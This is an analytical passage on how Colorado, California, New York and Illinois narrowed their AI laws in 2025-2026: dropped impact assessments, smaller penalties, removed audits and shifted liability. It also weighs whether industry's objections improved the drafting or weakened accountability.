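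Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly to change the act, but legislators agreed only to delay it. On 28 August they moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (DLA Piper, *Colorado*).

xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that the act violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally. The US Justice Department then moved to join the case. The suit mainly attacked the rules on algorithmic discrimination. The act was open to an equal protection challenge because it told firms to avoid unequal effects on protected groups but exempted tools used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

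No court decided whether those claims were right. Weiser and xAI jointly asked the judge to pause enforcement, and the judge agreed. Legislators then passed SB 26-189 by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) traces the new law to a working group Polis had formed, industry pressure and the lawsuit.

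The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody can test Cerkovnik's forecast that companies would leave, the Chamber's forecast that small firms would give up AI, or supporters' forecasts that impact assessments would reduce discrimination.

### What Colorado dropped and kept

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to avoid discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes, with an exemption for small deployers | No |
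| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

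Parts of Colorado's new act are stronger than its opponents' requests would suggest. The act applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. If a hiring score counted for 40% of a decision and an interview for 60%, New York City's audit law would not apply, but Colorado's notice duty would. Human reviewers must be trained, have the authority to change the result, look at the relevant evidence, and not simply defer to the software. These conditions make it harder for a firm to avoid the law by having someone approve whatever the software recommends.

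Some changes do look like better drafting. The 2026 act excludes calculators, spell-checkers, firewalls and tools that only organise information for a person to read. In discrimination lawsuits under other state laws, it requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither firm can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Dividing liability by fault addresses developers' complaint, made for years, that they might have to pay for a customer's misuse of their software.

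The loss of the assessments is more serious. Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of men and 18% of women. Under the 2024 act, most deployers would have had to look for that gap, record what they found, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. Under the 2026 act, a rejected woman will learn that the employer used the tool and how it affected the decision, but no one has to calculate the two percentages. She still needs them to prove disparate impact, and Mobley's case shows how hard they are to get.

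Colorado's general privacy law fills a small part of the gap. Firms that use automated profiling for important decisions must disclose whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and people can opt out in some cases. But a firm can comply by disclosing that it has done no evaluation. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that SB 26-189 does not make clear how the two laws fit together.

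### Enforcement and the new rules

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce it at first. The judge's order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same session. It bars enforcement for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. If the ruling came on 15 February 2027, for instance, firms would face no penalty for violations before 2 March. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still on hold in October.

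The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. This right to cure lasts until 2030 and does not protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. At a hearing on the draft rules in October 2026, Crenshaw, speaking for the US Chamber, acknowledged that the state had made constructive changes since September, then asked for more. He wanted "knowing" and "repeated" to mean systemic or uncorrected failures, which would let more companies use the right to cure. He also asked the state to estimate what the rules would cost, which was reasonable because it had published no figures. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups also objected to possible conflicts with existing laws. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

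### Amendments to SB 53

California's record is more direct about why a bill changed. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the ways Senator Wiener's bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Earlier 2025 text | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
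| Annual revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
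| Local frontier rules | Allowed | Barred |

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%. The legislature also exempted false statements about risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic had asked for dishonesty to be punished, and this version still punishes deliberate lies.

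Staff also recorded that the amendment made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. The final text counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face doesn't qualify on that ground. The staff's summary doesn't identify which categories the amendment narrowed, so such an attack might not have qualified under the earlier text either.

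CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet still held an "oppose unless amended" position on 11 September. They thanked Wiener for recent improvements but asked for a 60-day right to cure, a more flexible deadline for incident reports, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also wanted the bill to let companies withhold trade secrets without justifying each redaction. The legislature passed the bill without granting any of these requests. Staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions, because the latest amendments were only days old.

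The three associations also objected to the $500 million revenue test, arguing that a small developer can build a dangerous model and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom's expert group had made a similar point. But the associations wrongly suggested that SB 53 left out smaller developers altogether. It requires any developer whose model passes the computing threshold to publish a basic report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Extending the heaviest duties to small developers would also have imposed costs on start-ups, and opponents usually cite such costs as a reason to narrow a bill.

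### Amendments to the RAISE Act

New York made similar concessions after its legislature had passed the RAISE Act. In September 2025, California committee staff described the bill as carrying penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a size test based on computing spending with California's $500 million revenue test, and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the bill's only direct limit on what a developer could release.

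The staff said the New York bill included whistleblower protection for employees and contractors. The amended law lacks that protection, as well as the yearly audits that R Street Institute and its allies had opposed.

New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and created a new oversight office, so industry did not get everything it wanted. Hochul had complained that the bill's duties were not specific enough, and copying California's more detailed text addressed that. Her complaint can't explain the smaller penalty, though, because reducing a penalty does not make a duty clearer.

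### Splits within industry

The companies and their associations often disagreed. Workday congratulated Polis on signing SB 24-205 and urged other states to adopt a common approach, while the Colorado Technology Association attacked it. Workday and Microsoft also supported California's AB 2930, which CalChamber's coalition opposed. Both companies belong to BSA, which has supported impact assessments in several states.

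These companies had commercial reasons to support such laws. Workday already sells software to large employers, so a law that lets it assess its own products would add little to its costs and might reassure customers. A presumption of reasonable care could also help a firm in a dispute over bias, so supporters of regulation had reason to be wary of a bill based on Workday's model. But the company's support undercuts the claim that nobody could comply with impact assessment requirements.

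Anthropic's support for SB 53 raises a similar question of motive, because a rule that requires rivals to match its disclosures helps it compete. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would turn practices it already followed into legal duties, and that without the bill companies might face growing pressure to weaken their safety programmes. Its letter nevertheless described the bill accurately, and OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, later called for stronger rules. BSA, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association also opposed the bill, although BSA supported self-assessment in hiring and lending.

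In Illinois, BSA took the clearest industry position. Pensyl testified for BSA in April 2026, weeks before the legislature passed SB 315, that frontier safety involves national security and belongs in a single national law. She also opposed outside audits because no professional body certifies AI auditors and audits can expose trade secrets and personal data. Legislators included a yearly outside audit in SB 315 anyway. BSA's members by then included OpenAI and Microsoft, but a trade association's testimony is weak evidence of what any one member wanted. Anthropic, for example, had broken with most of the associations over SB 53.

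### Better drafting or weaker laws

One explanation for all these changes is that opponents found real flaws and legislators fixed them. That explanation fits the exclusion of spreadsheets and calculators, the division of liability by fault, and the removal of SB 1047's perjury clause. Refusing those changes would have made the bills worse without making the public safer.

The other explanation is that the objections led legislators to remove the provisions that would have changed companies' behaviour, or at least let outsiders check it. Washington's HB 1655 and California's AB 2013 lost their most demanding parts early, and later bills tended to lose theirs too. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask whether a smaller change would have answered the objection. BSA complained that a developer would have to warn every customer when one customer misused a tool. Limiting the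 warning to faults in the tool would have met that complaint, but Colorado eventually dropped the reporting duty altogether.

The same reasoning applies to audits. Pensyl's point that the auditing profession is immature was fair in 2026, but SB 53's audits were not due until 2030, and legislators could have delayed them again. Removing the audits left the public with only developers' own accounts of whether they had kept their promises, the question that OpenAI and the Midas Project dispute. Weaker accountability therefore better explains the largest changes to SB 53, as Winshell also concluded.

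Colorado is harder to judge because the lawsuit and the threat of federal action gave legislators another reason to drop the duty of care. A court might have blocked the whole act, including the notices, so giving up the discrimination rules may have saved the rest. But this better explains why legislators dropped the duty of care than why they dropped impact assessments. They could have still required firms to test systems and record the results without telling them what outcomes to avoid, although xAI might have challenged that too.

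Not all of the industry wanted the assessments removed. Five weeks before Polis signed the repeal, Pensyl told Illinois senators that BSA supported requiring risk programmes and impact assessments for high-risk AI. She noted that companies already did such assessments under privacy laws such as Colorado's.

Concessions also do not guarantee that a bill will pass. Bauer-Kahan removed most of the costly duties from AB 1018, but it still died in the Senate without a vote. Rodriguez's 2024 act passed with most of its duties intact, but its opponents then had two years to change it before any firm had to comply.
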